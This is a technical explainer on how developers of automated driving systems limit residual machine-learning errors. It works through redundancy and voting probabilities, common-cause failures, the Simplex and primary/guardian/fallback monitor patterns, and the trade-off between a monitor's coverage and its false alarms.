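# Limiting the risk from residual AI errors in automated driving: redundancy, monitoring, fallback and development measures

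## Residual AI errors in automated driving and the measures against them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that takes over steering, braking and accelerating for some or all of a trip. Most such systems now depend on machine learning. Engineers train neural networks on recorded examples to find pedestrians in camera images, predict where a cyclist will go next, or choose a path through traffic. An AI error is an output of such a learned component that is incorrect or does not meet requirements, such as an object list with a pedestrian missing. Some errors, called residual AI errors, remain after training and testing. Because developers cannot remove them all, they add measures around the learned components that are meant to keep an error from causing a crash.

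### From sensors to motion

The classical design is a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data many times a second. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with positions, sizes and classes, while localization locates the car on a stored map. Prediction extends each object's path a few seconds ahead. Planning picks a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point, and control converts it into commands for the steering, brakes and motor. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, call one complete run from sensors to planned motion a channel. They exclude the actuators because several channels in one car share them.

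An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a trajectory, or the steering and acceleration values directly. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes an intermediate form, ChauffeurNet, a network that takes existing bounding boxes around objects as input and does prediction and planning in one step.

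Modular and end-to-end systems differ in what an engineer can inspect for safety. If a modular system overlooks a pedestrian, the pedestrian is missing from its object list, and a second detector can reveal the omission. An end-to-end model may produce no object list, in which case the error first appears as a trajectory that does not slow down. Any check then has to use that trajectory or an independent view of the scene.

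### Who acts as fallback at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the usual scale of automation. In how they handle AI errors, its levels differ mainly in the fallback, which is whatever takes over when the main driving function can no longer be trusted.

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road throughout and corrects the car immediately when needed. The driver is therefore the fallback for every error, including errors that no part of the system has detected. At Level 3, the system performs the complete driving task within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it. The person at the wheel may look away but has to respond to a request to intervene. According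 to the role table in *Level of Driving Automation*, that person also decides whether and how to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually standstill, in which a trip ends for safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that alerts the driver when the traffic clears or a snowstorm begins. At Level 4, the system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticised the J3016 definition of this condition as ambiguous.

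Contrary to a common misreading, a Level 3 driver has no duty to look out for objects that the system overlooks while the system is free of faults. If the system misses a pedestrian, it issues no request to intervene unless another part of the system detects the miss. The human fallback therefore helps only against errors that the car has already detected or that are otherwise obvious.

### Faults, functional insufficiencies and the chain to harm

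A fault is a defect in hardware or software, such as a flipped memory bit or a deadlocked process. A functional insufficiency is a limit of performance or specification that leads to an unsafe output although nothing has failed. The second term comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Typical causes include a function that cannot perceive its surroundings correctly and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly, and the standard links these causes to machine learning in particular. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be classed as a type of systematic fault, but the distinction is practical because the remedies differ. Error-correcting memory and watchdog timers catch corrupted values and stalled processes, but they cannot catch a wrong output from a neural network that is running without a fault.

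The distinction is not always clear. When Fu and colleagues ran driving software in a simulator on an overloaded graphics processor, the computer dropped video frames and the software missed objects. The processor lacked the capacity to handle the scene, although nothing had broken.

A car is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet street at dusk, with a pedestrian in dark clothing ahead. Rain and poor light form the triggering condition, the feature of the scene that sets off the error. The functional insufficiency is the camera network's weakness with low-contrast figures, which has existed since training ended but did no damage in dry daylight. Together they produce the AI error, which is that the object list omits the pedestrian in frame after frame. ISO 21448 calls a wrong result of this kind an "output insufficiency". The planning function works correctly, but it holds the speed because the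 list it receives is wrong. This is already hazardous behaviour, but it causes harm only if the pedestrian steps off the kerb and neither the driver nor the car reacts in time.

At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 m each second, and at a deceleration of 5 m/s², a plausible value for wet asphalt, it needs about 19 m to stop. If the network detects the pedestrian at 40 m, the car stops well before reaching the pedestrian. If detection comes two seconds later, only about 12 m remain, and the car is still travelling at about 30 km/h when it reaches the pedestrian, even if it brakes instantly. A late detection can therefore be nearly as bad as none, so measures against this error have to catch it early.

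Wrong outputs include more than missed pedestrians. Fu and colleagues watched 32 public road-test videos, a little over ten hours from nine brands of system, and compared the street with what each car displayed. They found 71 driving scenarios with wrong outputs and judged 62 of them safety-critical, because a hazard could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had acted differently. These counts are weak evidence of how often errors happen, since people choose which drives to film and post, and the safety-critical judgments rest on an observer's extrapolation. The list of 16 error types drawn from the videos and California's disengagement reports is more useful. It includes a wrong position of the car itself, missed objects, wrongly predicted paths and a misjudged weather class, which can leave the camera in use in light it cannot handle.

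### Missed objects and phantom objects

A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the car fails to detect. A phantom object, or false positive, is one that the car detects but that isn't there, as when the network mistakes a reflection for a person. Misses lead to collisions with the undetected object, while phantoms lead to sudden braking and swerving, which other drivers do not expect and which can cause rear-end collisions. Fu and colleagues consider phantoms generally less severe than misses, though phantoms reduce comfort and the share of time the system can stay engaged.

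A detector typically gives each candidate object a score, and engineers choose the score above which a candidate counts as an object. Lowering this threshold reduces missed objects, such as a faint figure in the rain, but increases false detections from spray and reflections. Raising it has the opposite effect. Better sensors or better training can reduce both errors at once.

The same trade-off arises when two channels report on the same scene. Cheng and colleagues compare two simple rules. Under OR, the car accepts an object if either channel reports it, and under AND, only if both do. Suppose each channel misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a nonexistent object in 1% of empty scenes, and that the channels err independently, which is a generous assumption.

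| Rule | Missed pedestrians | Phantoms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1% | 1% |
| OR | 0.01% | about 2% |
| AND | about 2% | 0.01% |

The drawback of OR is phantom detections, because much of a drive consists of scenes with nobody in the car's path. At ten frames a second, a phantom rate of one frame in 100,000 still means a phantom roughly every three hours. Developers usually require an object to persist over several frames before the car brakes for it, which removes many phantoms but uses up some of the reaction time worked out above.

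### Why errors remain after development

Engineers can specify the correct output for most software and test against it, but nobody can specify "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Cheng and colleagues point out that the labelled training data serve as the specification instead, and whatever the data leave out remains unspecified.

Training data omit many unusual situations because each one is rare, even though together they are common. If a situation occurs on average *p* times per kilometre, the chance that a data set of *D* kilometres contains no example of it is e<sup>−pD</sup>. For a situation that occurs once in 10 million km and a data set of 1 million km, that chance is about 90%. If there are 1,000 different situations, each equally rare, the data set contains around 95 of them, and a car meets one of the other 905 about every 11,000 km, which for many private cars is less than a year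 of driving. These figures are invented, and a network often copes with situations absent from its training data, but the example shows why ten times more data reduces the problem without eliminating it, since real traffic also includes far rarer situations.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, warns that repeated reinforcement on common cases biases a model away from rare but real ones. It also notes that each retraining moves the model away from the behaviour that engineers tested, so an update that fixes a known error also makes the earlier test results weaker evidence about the new model.

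Errors can also arise from distribution shift, when the data in operation differ markedly from the training data. For example, road markings may differ from those in the city where the model was trained, new types of scooter may appear, or a camera may age. A test score from before the shift then no longer shows how well the car performs on the road.

### Five families of measures

| Family | What it does | Example |
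|---|---|---|
| Development measures | Make errors rarer before release | Adding artificial rain and darkness to training images |
| Diverse redundancy | Runs several channels that fail in different situations | A camera-only channel beside a radar and lidar channel |
| Safety monitors | Check inputs, outputs or planned motion while driving | Blocking a trajectory that leaves too little distance to the car ahead |
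| Fallback | Takes over from a main function that is no longer trustworthy | Pulling onto the hard shoulder and stopping |
| Off-board measures | Act from outside the vehicle | An operator suspending service during heavy rain |

The redundancy example is Mobileye's design as Fu and colleagues describe it. Its weak point is common causes, conditions such as fog or shared training data that make several channels fail together. Monitors are judged by their coverage, the share of dangerous errors they detect in time, and by their false alarms, reactions when no dangerous error is present. Coverage and false alarms involve the same trade-off as misses and phantoms in the system being monitored.

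The families of measures also depend on each other. Detecting an error doesn't help unless the monitor can trigger a fallback, and an automatic fallback needs something to trigger it. The fallback may be a minimal risk manoeuvre, an automatic manoeuvre that aims to reach a minimal risk condition, but stopping in a live lane is also dangerous. Restricting the ODD prevents some errors from arising, since a car that never drives in heavy rain never has to detect pedestrians in it. This works only if the car, or someone outside it, recognises heavy rain.

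### The three ISO documents

The ISO 26262 series covers functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, which determines how rigorously developers must implement them. The series assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended.

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that this assumption leaves out, those from functional insufficiencies, with measures for design, testing and operation.

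ISO published the third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. It adapts the other two documents to AI elements, including AI used as a safety mechanism, and calls for each project to make its own argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

As of early October 2026, none of the three has a newer edition in force, but ISO is preparing successors to all of them. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), which covers hardware and would replace that part of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, has a twelve-week ballot dated 14 October. The revision of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July. ISO/PAS 8800 is to be expanded into a series of full standards, and on 7 October ISO registered the first two projects, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), on definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles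 — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), on general requirements.

### Kinds of evidence

There are five kinds of evidence on how well the measures work, including probability theory, controlled experiments and published designs. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much a second channel helps for an assumed overlap between the two channels' failures, but not to find the actual overlap. Controlled experiments can measure the overlap, but only on a particular data set or in a simulator where the experimenters chose conditions such as rain. Published designs describe what manufacturers say they build, but seldom include data on how often a given layer caught an error.

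Fleet data come from real streets and include causes that nobody thought to simulate. However, they record the performance of the whole system on roads its operator chose, so a low crash rate does not show which layer was responsible. Accident investigations can reconstruct what each layer detected and when, to a fraction of a second, but they do not cover the cases in which a monitor prevented an accident.

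Each kind of evidence therefore has to fill gaps in the others. Suppose an experiment finds that radar detects most of the pedestrians that a camera misses in rain. The finding applies in traffic only if production cars run the radar as a separate channel and the two sensors share no weakness that was absent from the experiment. A published design can show whether the radar is separate, but a shared weakness may appear only in fleet data or an accident report.

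## Probability theory: how much redundancy helps when channels fail together

Adding a second or third channel reduces risk only to the extent that the channels fail in different situations. The simplest calculation assumes that failures are independent, meaning that a failure in one channel does not change the probability of a failure in another. Real channels are seldom independent, and assuming that they are can make a design look many times safer than it is.

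### Three independent channels

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. Engineers call this rule two-out-of-three voting. Let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>3</sub> be the probabilities that each sensor misses a pedestrian or detects the person too late for the car to stop. The car fails to brake if exactly two sensors miss or if all three do. If failures are independent, the probability that sensors 1 and 2 miss while sensor 3 detects is p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>3</sub>), and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. Adding the three pairs and the triple miss, p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub>, gives

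p = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>3</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub> − 2p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>p<sub>3</sub>.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system and applies this formula to an example. Werling and colleagues caution that they chose the numbers for clarity rather than realism. In 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Dividing misses by encounters would put the best sensor's failure probability at zero, which 1,000 encounters cannot establish. The paper instead treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test and updates that assumption with the results. For f misses in n encounters, the average of the updated distribution is (f + 1)/(n + 2), so the three estimates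 are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. With these estimates, the voter's failure probability is about 1.1 in 100,000. Plain division would have given 2 in a million, about five times lower.

An engineer who tested the whole system and recorded only whether the car stopped would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Testing the sensors separately therefore needs about 100 times less data. The reduction is greater when the requirement is stricter. In another of BMW's examples, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane and the car may fail to react in at most 5 of 10 million encounters. Demonstrating this on the complete system would take about 2 million trials without a failure. Three equally good, independent channels would meet the requirement if each failed about 4 times in 10,000, a rate that about 2,500 failure-free trials per channel would support.

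This saving depends entirely on independence, and the test is too small to check it. If the sensors in the pedestrian example fail independently, 1,000 encounters should contain on average 0.01 cases in which two sensors miss the same person. The test would almost certainly record none, and would probably still record none if joint misses were 20 times more common. In the blocked-lane example, a condition that disabled all three channels in one encounter out of 2 million would use up the entire allowance by itself.

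### Why separately developed channels still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs developed independently do not fail independently. They studied programs that separate teams write to the same specification, in the hope that a majority vote will remove each team's mistakes. Their model assigns each input x a probability θ(x) that a program fails on x if it is chosen at random from all those such teams might write. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function. For a pedestrian detector, x would be one encounter with a pedestrian and θ(x) the probability that a newly developed detector misses that person.

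For one fixed encounter, two separately developed channels fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². On the road, however, a car meets many different encounters. The probability that both channels fail in a randomly chosen one is the average of θ(x)², which by the definition of variance equals

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is the probability of joint failure if the channels fail independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all encounters are equally difficult, so assuming independence underestimates joint failures whenever difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If both conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26% of double tosses instead of 25%. Neither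 coin influences the other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the 0.6 condition applies, just as a miss by one channel makes it more likely that the encounter is difficult.

The effect is small for the coins but can be large for rare failures. Suppose each of three channels fails with probability 0.1 in 1% of encounters, such as those with pedestrians in dark clothing in heavy rain, and with probability 0.001 in all others. Each channel then fails in about 1 of 500 encounters overall.

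- In the hard situations, the two-out-of-three voter fails with probability 3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028.
- In the others, it fails about 3 times in a million.
- Weighted by how common the situations are, the total is about 2.8 in 10,000.

Putting the average of 1 in 500 into the independence formula gives 1.2 in 100,000, which is about 24 times too low. Voting still makes the system seven times more reliable than a single channel, but the factor would be almost 170 under the formula. A test with 1,000 encounters would not reveal the difference, because it has a 75% chance of containing no voter failure.

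Hard situations account for half of each channel's failures but 99% of the voter's. Halving the channels' failure probability in either the hard or the ordinary situations lowers each channel's average failure probability by a quarter. The voter's failure probability falls by almost three quarters if the improvement is in the hard situations, but by less than 1% if it is in the ordinary ones. A better average score on a large test set may therefore add almost nothing to the safety of a redundant system. If the car can reliably recognise the hard situations, excluding them from the ODD would reduce the voter's failure probability to about 3 in a million.

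The apparent size of the loss also depends on the measure. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the reliability gain expected under independence that voting delivers. In the example above, this is a reassuring 86%, even though the car misses 24 times more pedestrians than the independence formula predicts. The ratio of failure probabilities is more informative for rare and severe failures.

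### More channels, and the limits of the average

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how the failure probability changes as the number of versions grows. Since they had no measurements of difficulty, they assumed that about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and that each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of programs to fail. Under these assumptions, five versions with a majority vote fail about 100 times less often than one version, whereas the independence formula predicts that they fail more than 100,000 times less often. Reaching a failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

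Voting can even increase the probability of failure. If more than half of all possible versions fail on some input, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong on that input than a single version is, and adding versions raises the probability of failure further. For example, if each channel fails on an input with probability 0.6, a two-out-of-three voter fails with probability 0.65. Eckhardt and Lee proved that, on average, voting is no worse than a single version if no input makes more than half of all possible versions fail. This condition might not hold for channels that all tend to fail on objects missing from their training data.

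Experiments with ordinary software agree with the model. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1986 test in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two-out-of-three combinations were still ten times more reliable on average than single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern in AI-written software, with 429 coincident failures among 48 programs where independence predicts about 115.

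The Eckhardt-Lee formula describes the average over all pairs of channels that the development process might have produced. A manufacturer builds one particular pair, which may do better or worse than that average. The variance is also hard to estimate, so *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* treats the model as essentially conceptual. The model shows which assumption is unsafe, but it does not provide a number for a safety case.

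### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to processes that differ on purpose. Method A and method B, for instance a camera network and a radar tracker, each have their own difficulty function, and the joint failure probability becomes

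P(both fail) = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>.

The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative if situations that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two channels can then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

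Suppose the three channels from the earlier example each still fail with probability 0.1 in 1% of situations and 0.001 otherwise, but the hard 1% is different for each channel. The camera might fail more often in low sun, the lidar in spray and the radar when people stand beside metal railings. Each channel is as reliable overall as before, but the voter now fails about 0.9 times in 100,000, compared with 28 when all three share their hard situations and 1.2 under independence. Nearly all of this improvement comes from removing the shared weaknesses. Negative covariance lowers the failure rate only about 25% below the independent case here, so a developer has much more to gain from finding shared weaknesses than from seeking channels that compensate for each other perfectly.

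*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the Littlewood-Miller model to neural networks and lists three conditions under which diverse design choices lead to fewer shared failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, their failures must stem from different factors, and none may be superior to the others. The last condition is hard to meet in cars, because one sensor is often clearly better for a given task.

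Using different methods does not guarantee a negative covariance either. If both difficulty functions rise with the same condition, the covariance cannot be negative, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out for AI systems that write and check software. Darkness makes detection harder for a camera but hardly affects a lidar, which supplies its own light. Dense fog impairs both. The covariance for the same two sensors can therefore differ between a dry city with dark streets and a foggy coast, so a developer can't assume that a value measured in one ODD holds in another.

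### Common causes in a car

Werling and colleagues drop the independence assumption later in their framework and give examples of what breaks it. Radar and lidar algorithms sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background, so both may miss a stopped car at the same time. Under two-out-of-three voting, they then outvote a camera that detects it. Werling and colleagues propose estimating each channel's performance separately for each type of scenario, here for stationary objects only. The object's motion then no longer contributes to the hidden variation in difficulty, but factors such as rain and dirt still do.

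A common cause can also affect measures that do different jobs. In another BMW example, the car detects a failure in its steering control and relies on braking to stop safely. If the failure arose on a slippery road, the same surface also lengthens the stopping distance, so the fallback is less effective when it is needed.

Rain similarly shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. At 50 km/h, a car that can decelerate at only 3 m/s² on a slippery road needs about 32 m to stop, so it avoids a pedestrian detected at 40 m but hits one detected at 30 m. If it could brake at 5 m/s², it would stop in 19 m and avoid the pedestrian even with detection at 30 m. A calculation that treats the two effects as independent underestimates how often they occur together. Werling and colleagues model such links with Bayesian networks, diagrams that record which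 uncertain quantities depend directly on each other.

Werling and colleagues also mention a simpler alternative, the beta-factor model from reliability engineering, which assigns a fixed share β of a channel's failures to common causes. Two channels with failure probability p then fail together with a probability of at least βp, so adding the second channel can reduce the failure probability by at most a factor of 1/β. When all channels in the worked example share their hard situations, about 5% of one channel's failures coincide with a failure of a given other channel, which would limit the gain to a factor of about 20. They note that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures. In this example, two channels fail together about once in 10,000 encounters, so collecting even ten such events would take around 100,000 encounters.

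Identical copies are the extreme case. The Ariane 5 rocket that was lost carried two inertial reference units with the same hardware and software, and a numeric overflow shut down first the backup and then, just afterwards, the active unit (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023, *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*). Two computers that run the same neural network on the same image likewise protect against a broken processor but not against an AI error. Slightly different inputs, for instance from two cameras, may help, but the benefit varies widely. In an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues cite, programs that had failed on one input failed again on a slightly altered one with a probability between 0 and 99%, depending on the fault.

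In BMW's example, developers train the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent data sets and check the shared training tools for errors. However, Ashmore and colleagues stress that multiple program versions cannot correct a wrong requirement, and training on separate data does not correct one either. For example, annotators for every data set might follow the same labelling guideline to ignore people sitting on the ground.

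The voting formula also leaves out everything the channels share after the vote. Eckhardt and Lee assume a perfect voter, and Werling and colleagues assume in their example that the voter, being simple, works as specified. If the voter, the lane estimate or the brakes failed in 1 of 100,000 encounters, the failure probability in the pedestrian example would almost double from 1.1 in 100,000.

### One-out-of-two, two-out-of-two and two-out-of-three

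One-out-of-two is the OR rule for two channels, and two-out-of-two is the AND rule. Two-out-of-three voting needs a third channel, but it prevents a single wrong channel from suppressing a necessary reaction or triggering a false one.

The table compares the three rules for channels that each miss 199 of 100,000 pedestrians and report phantoms in 199 of 100,000 empty scenes. In the columns marked "shared", every channel has an error probability of 0.1 in the same 1% of situations and 0.001 elsewhere, as in the worked example. For simplicity, phantoms follow the same pattern as misses.

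| The car brakes if | Missed, independent | Missed, shared | Phantoms, independent | Phantoms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two channels reports an object | 0.4 | 10 | 398 | 388 |
| Both channels report it | 398 | 388 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Two of three channels report it | 1.2 | 28 | 1.2 | 28 |

*All figures are per 100,000 encounters or empty scenes.*

Situations that are hard for all channels barely change the large error probabilities but multiply the small ones by about 25. Each rule therefore loses the most protection against the type of error it prevents best. One-out-of-two remains the best rule against missed pedestrians, but it produces a phantom in nearly 4 of 1,000 empty scenes. Compared with it, two-out-of-three voting misses almost three times as many pedestrians but reduces phantoms by a factor of 14.

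The voting rules also determine how early the car reacts, which a table of hits and misses does not show. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian at 60 m, the lidar at 45 m and the radar at 20 m. Two-out-of-three voting starts braking at 45 m, when the second sensor reports the person. With only the camera and the radar, one-out-of-two voting starts braking at 60 m and two-out-of-two at 20 m. At 50 km/h on wet asphalt, 20 m leaves almost no margin. Werling and colleagues model the detection distance in their more detailed example because a late detection can still reduce the collision speed or prevent the crash.

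### When correct channels disagree

Voting works on yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but it works badly on trajectories because there is often more than one correct answer. Suppose a van blocks half of the lane. One planner passes it on the left, a second passes more slowly and with a wider gap, and a third waits behind it for oncoming traffic to clear. All three trajectories may be safe, but no two are identical. A voter that requires an exact match therefore finds no majority and would have to treat three correct channels as failed. Averaging the trajectories does not solve this, because a path halfway between passing the van and stopping behind it may run into the van's rear corner.

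A tolerance, such as accepting two paths that stay within half a metre of each other, helps with small differences but not with a choice between passing and waiting. Even nearly identical calculations can lead to opposite choices. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that programs that make decisions by comparing finite-precision numbers cannot guarantee consistent results. If a planner passes the van only when the oncoming car is at least 120 m away, one channel may calculate 120.1 m and go while another calculates 119.9 m and waits. Channels with different sensors disagree by much more than rounding errors. Fu and colleagues relay the conclusion that this inconsistency, which engineers call replica indeterminism, makes majority voting unsuitable for diverse driving channels.

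One solution is to have the channels vote on a narrower question. In BMW's blocked-lane example, each channel checks only whether an object in the car's lane is closer than a safety distance that depends on speed, and emergency braking starts when two channels request it. Channels can still disagree near the limit, but the disagreement ends as the car gets closer to the object. At 50 km/h, two estimates that differ by 1 m reach the limit only 0.07 seconds apart. However, such a vote covers only one hazard and does not prevent, for example, a swerve into the path of a car in the next lane.

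Fu and colleagues propose cross-channel analysis instead. The system checks each channel's planned trajectory against the other channels' object lists, gives each channel a safety score and hands control to the one that seems least likely to be wrong. An unusual but safe trajectory can score well. But if every object list omits the same pedestrian, a trajectory that hits the pedestrian also scores well. If only one list contains the pedestrian, the designer has to decide how much weight to give a single report, which is again a choice between missed objects and phantom objects.

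## Theory of safety monitors and fallback: what can be proved

Voting requires several channels that can each solve the same difficult task. A safety monitor can be much simpler, because checking a plan is usually easier than making one. Planning a path through a busy junction may take a large neural network, but a short conventional program can check whether that path leaves enough room to stop. If engineers prove that this program is correct and that a reliable fallback takes over whenever it rejects a plan, safety no longer depends on the quality of the network's plans. Such proofs hold only under stated assumptions, and in traffic the hardest one to satisfy is that the monitor has accurate information about where other road users are.

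### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. It combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Engineers have proved a slow sorting method correct but cannot prove a faster one correct. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the items but not to change, add or delete them. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore always correct, and a faulty fast program can only waste time.

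No such test exists for a driving command, since many different commands can be right in the same situation. Sha's solution is to check the consequence instead. A command is acceptable, even if it is not the best one, as long as a simple controller can still keep the system safe afterwards. In a car, this works as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes the next steering and acceleration command.
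2. The switching logic predicts the position and speed that would result.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the car to a safe stop from there, the command goes to the actuators.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, call the states that pass this test the recovery region. This region is smaller than the set of safe states because a car that brakes just before it reaches a wall still hits the wall. Foo gives this reason in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's article.

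Suppose the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay, and a lorry is standing in the lane ahead. At 20 m/s, the recovery region begins 60 m from the lorry, which allows 10 m for the delay and 50 m for braking. At 10 m/s, it begins at 17.5 m. The complex controller can take any action outside these distances, so nobody has to prove anything about its neural networks.

The burden of proof falls on the switching logic and the simple controller, because the simple controller takes over if the complex one fails. If the switching logic fails, it may leave a faulty controller in charge, and if the simple controller fails after a switch, there is no further fallback. Sha therefore requires proof that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works correctly under all the faults considered. His practical example is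 the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on the proven control laws of the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Sha also argues on economic grounds for a simple core. In the model Foo presents, a program's reliability falls exponentially with its complexity divided by the effort spent on it. Splitting a fixed budget among three equally complex programs makes each of them less reliable. If one program with the full budget fails 10% of the time, each of the three fails 27% of the time, and a two-out-of-three vote fails 18% of the time. Voting is better in this model when the single program fails less than about 4% of the time, but only if the three fail independently.

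### From monitor/actuator to primary/guardian/fallback

The monitor/actuator pattern, also known as doer/checker, is the most basic design of this kind for cars. The "actuator" is the main driving function, not the brakes or the steering. It plans a trajectory, and the monitor either passes the trajectory on or blocks it. As Fu and colleagues describe the pattern, the monitor shuts down the main channel in a fail-silent way, meaning it produces no output rather than a wrong one. That suits a machine that is safe when it stops receiving commands, but a car at 100 km/h still needs someone or something to steer it. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of a clear fallback as a disadvantage of only withholding the trajectory. Some designs instead limit the command to a safe range, for example by capping the speed.

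Doer/checker/fallback adds a separate part that can stop the car. If the doer plans a collision and the checker detects it, the fallback takes over. If the checker misses the error, the dangerous plan reaches the actuators, even though the fallback may have a safe one ready. If the checker wrongly rejects a good plan, the car stops needlessly. A broken fallback has no visible effect until the car needs it, so the car has to test it continually during normal driving. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that developers often keep the fallback simple so that its behaviour is predictable, but that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway does not put the car in a safe state.

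Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance and automated driving systems, calls its version primary/guardian/fallback. The primary and the fallback are both complete driving systems that plan their own trajectories. The guardian only checks whether the primary's trajectory is safe and feasible. If it rejects that trajectory, the car follows the fallback's. Unlike majority voting, this design also works for questions with many possible answers, such as where the lane runs.

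| Pattern | Who plans | Who judges | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Complex controller | Switching logic with a recovery region | Simple, verified controller |
| Monitor/actuator | Main driving function | Monitor | Nobody, or a limit on the command |
| Doer/checker/fallback | Doer | Checker | Separate fallback, usually a simple stop |
| Primary/guardian/fallback | Primary | Guardian | Second complete driving system |

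In Mobileye's pattern, a wrong rejection by the guardian does no harm as long as the fallback's plan is also safe, because the car continues on a different trajectory. However, the fallback is now as complex as the primary, so engineers cannot verify it in the way Simplex requires. Mobileye also describes no check on the fallback's plan. Werling and colleagues think BMW's design strongly resembles both patterns that include a fallback.

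Switching is a source of errors in all of these designs. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect how the handover between redundant systems can fail. For example, two systems might both act as if they were in control, or each might wait for the other to act.

### The remaining risk, and when a stricter monitor increases it

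A simple formula combines the ways in which a monitored car can still come to harm. Let e be the probability of a dangerous AI error in a given situation, c the monitor's coverage and f the chance that the fallback fails after a correct alarm. Let a be the false-alarm rate and s the chance that a needless fallback does harm. The remaining risk is

R = e(1 − c) + e·c·f + (1 − e)·a·s.

The terms stand for errors that the monitor misses, errors that it detects but the fallback fails to handle, and harm from false alarms. Without a monitor, c and a are both zero and the remaining risk is e. A monitor can make a car less safe because its false alarms cause additional harm.

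Suppose a dangerous error occurs in 1 of 100,000 situations, the fallback fails 5% of the times the car needs it, and 1 in 1,000 needless fallbacks causes harm, such as a rear-end collision. The table shows invented figures for 10 million situations, which contain 100 dangerous errors.

| Monitor | Coverage | False alarms | Missed errors | Failed fallbacks | Harm from false alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
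| None | 0% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Lenient | 80% | 10 | 20 | 4 | 0.01 | 24 |
| Medium | 95% | 1,000 | 5 | 4.8 | 1 | 11 |
| Strict | 99% | 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 26 |

The strict monitor misses the fewest errors but leaves a higher total risk than the lenient one. It detects four more errors than the medium setting, and the fallback handles an average of 3.8 of them. This gain would justify up to 3,800 additional false alarms, but the strict monitor produces 19,000.

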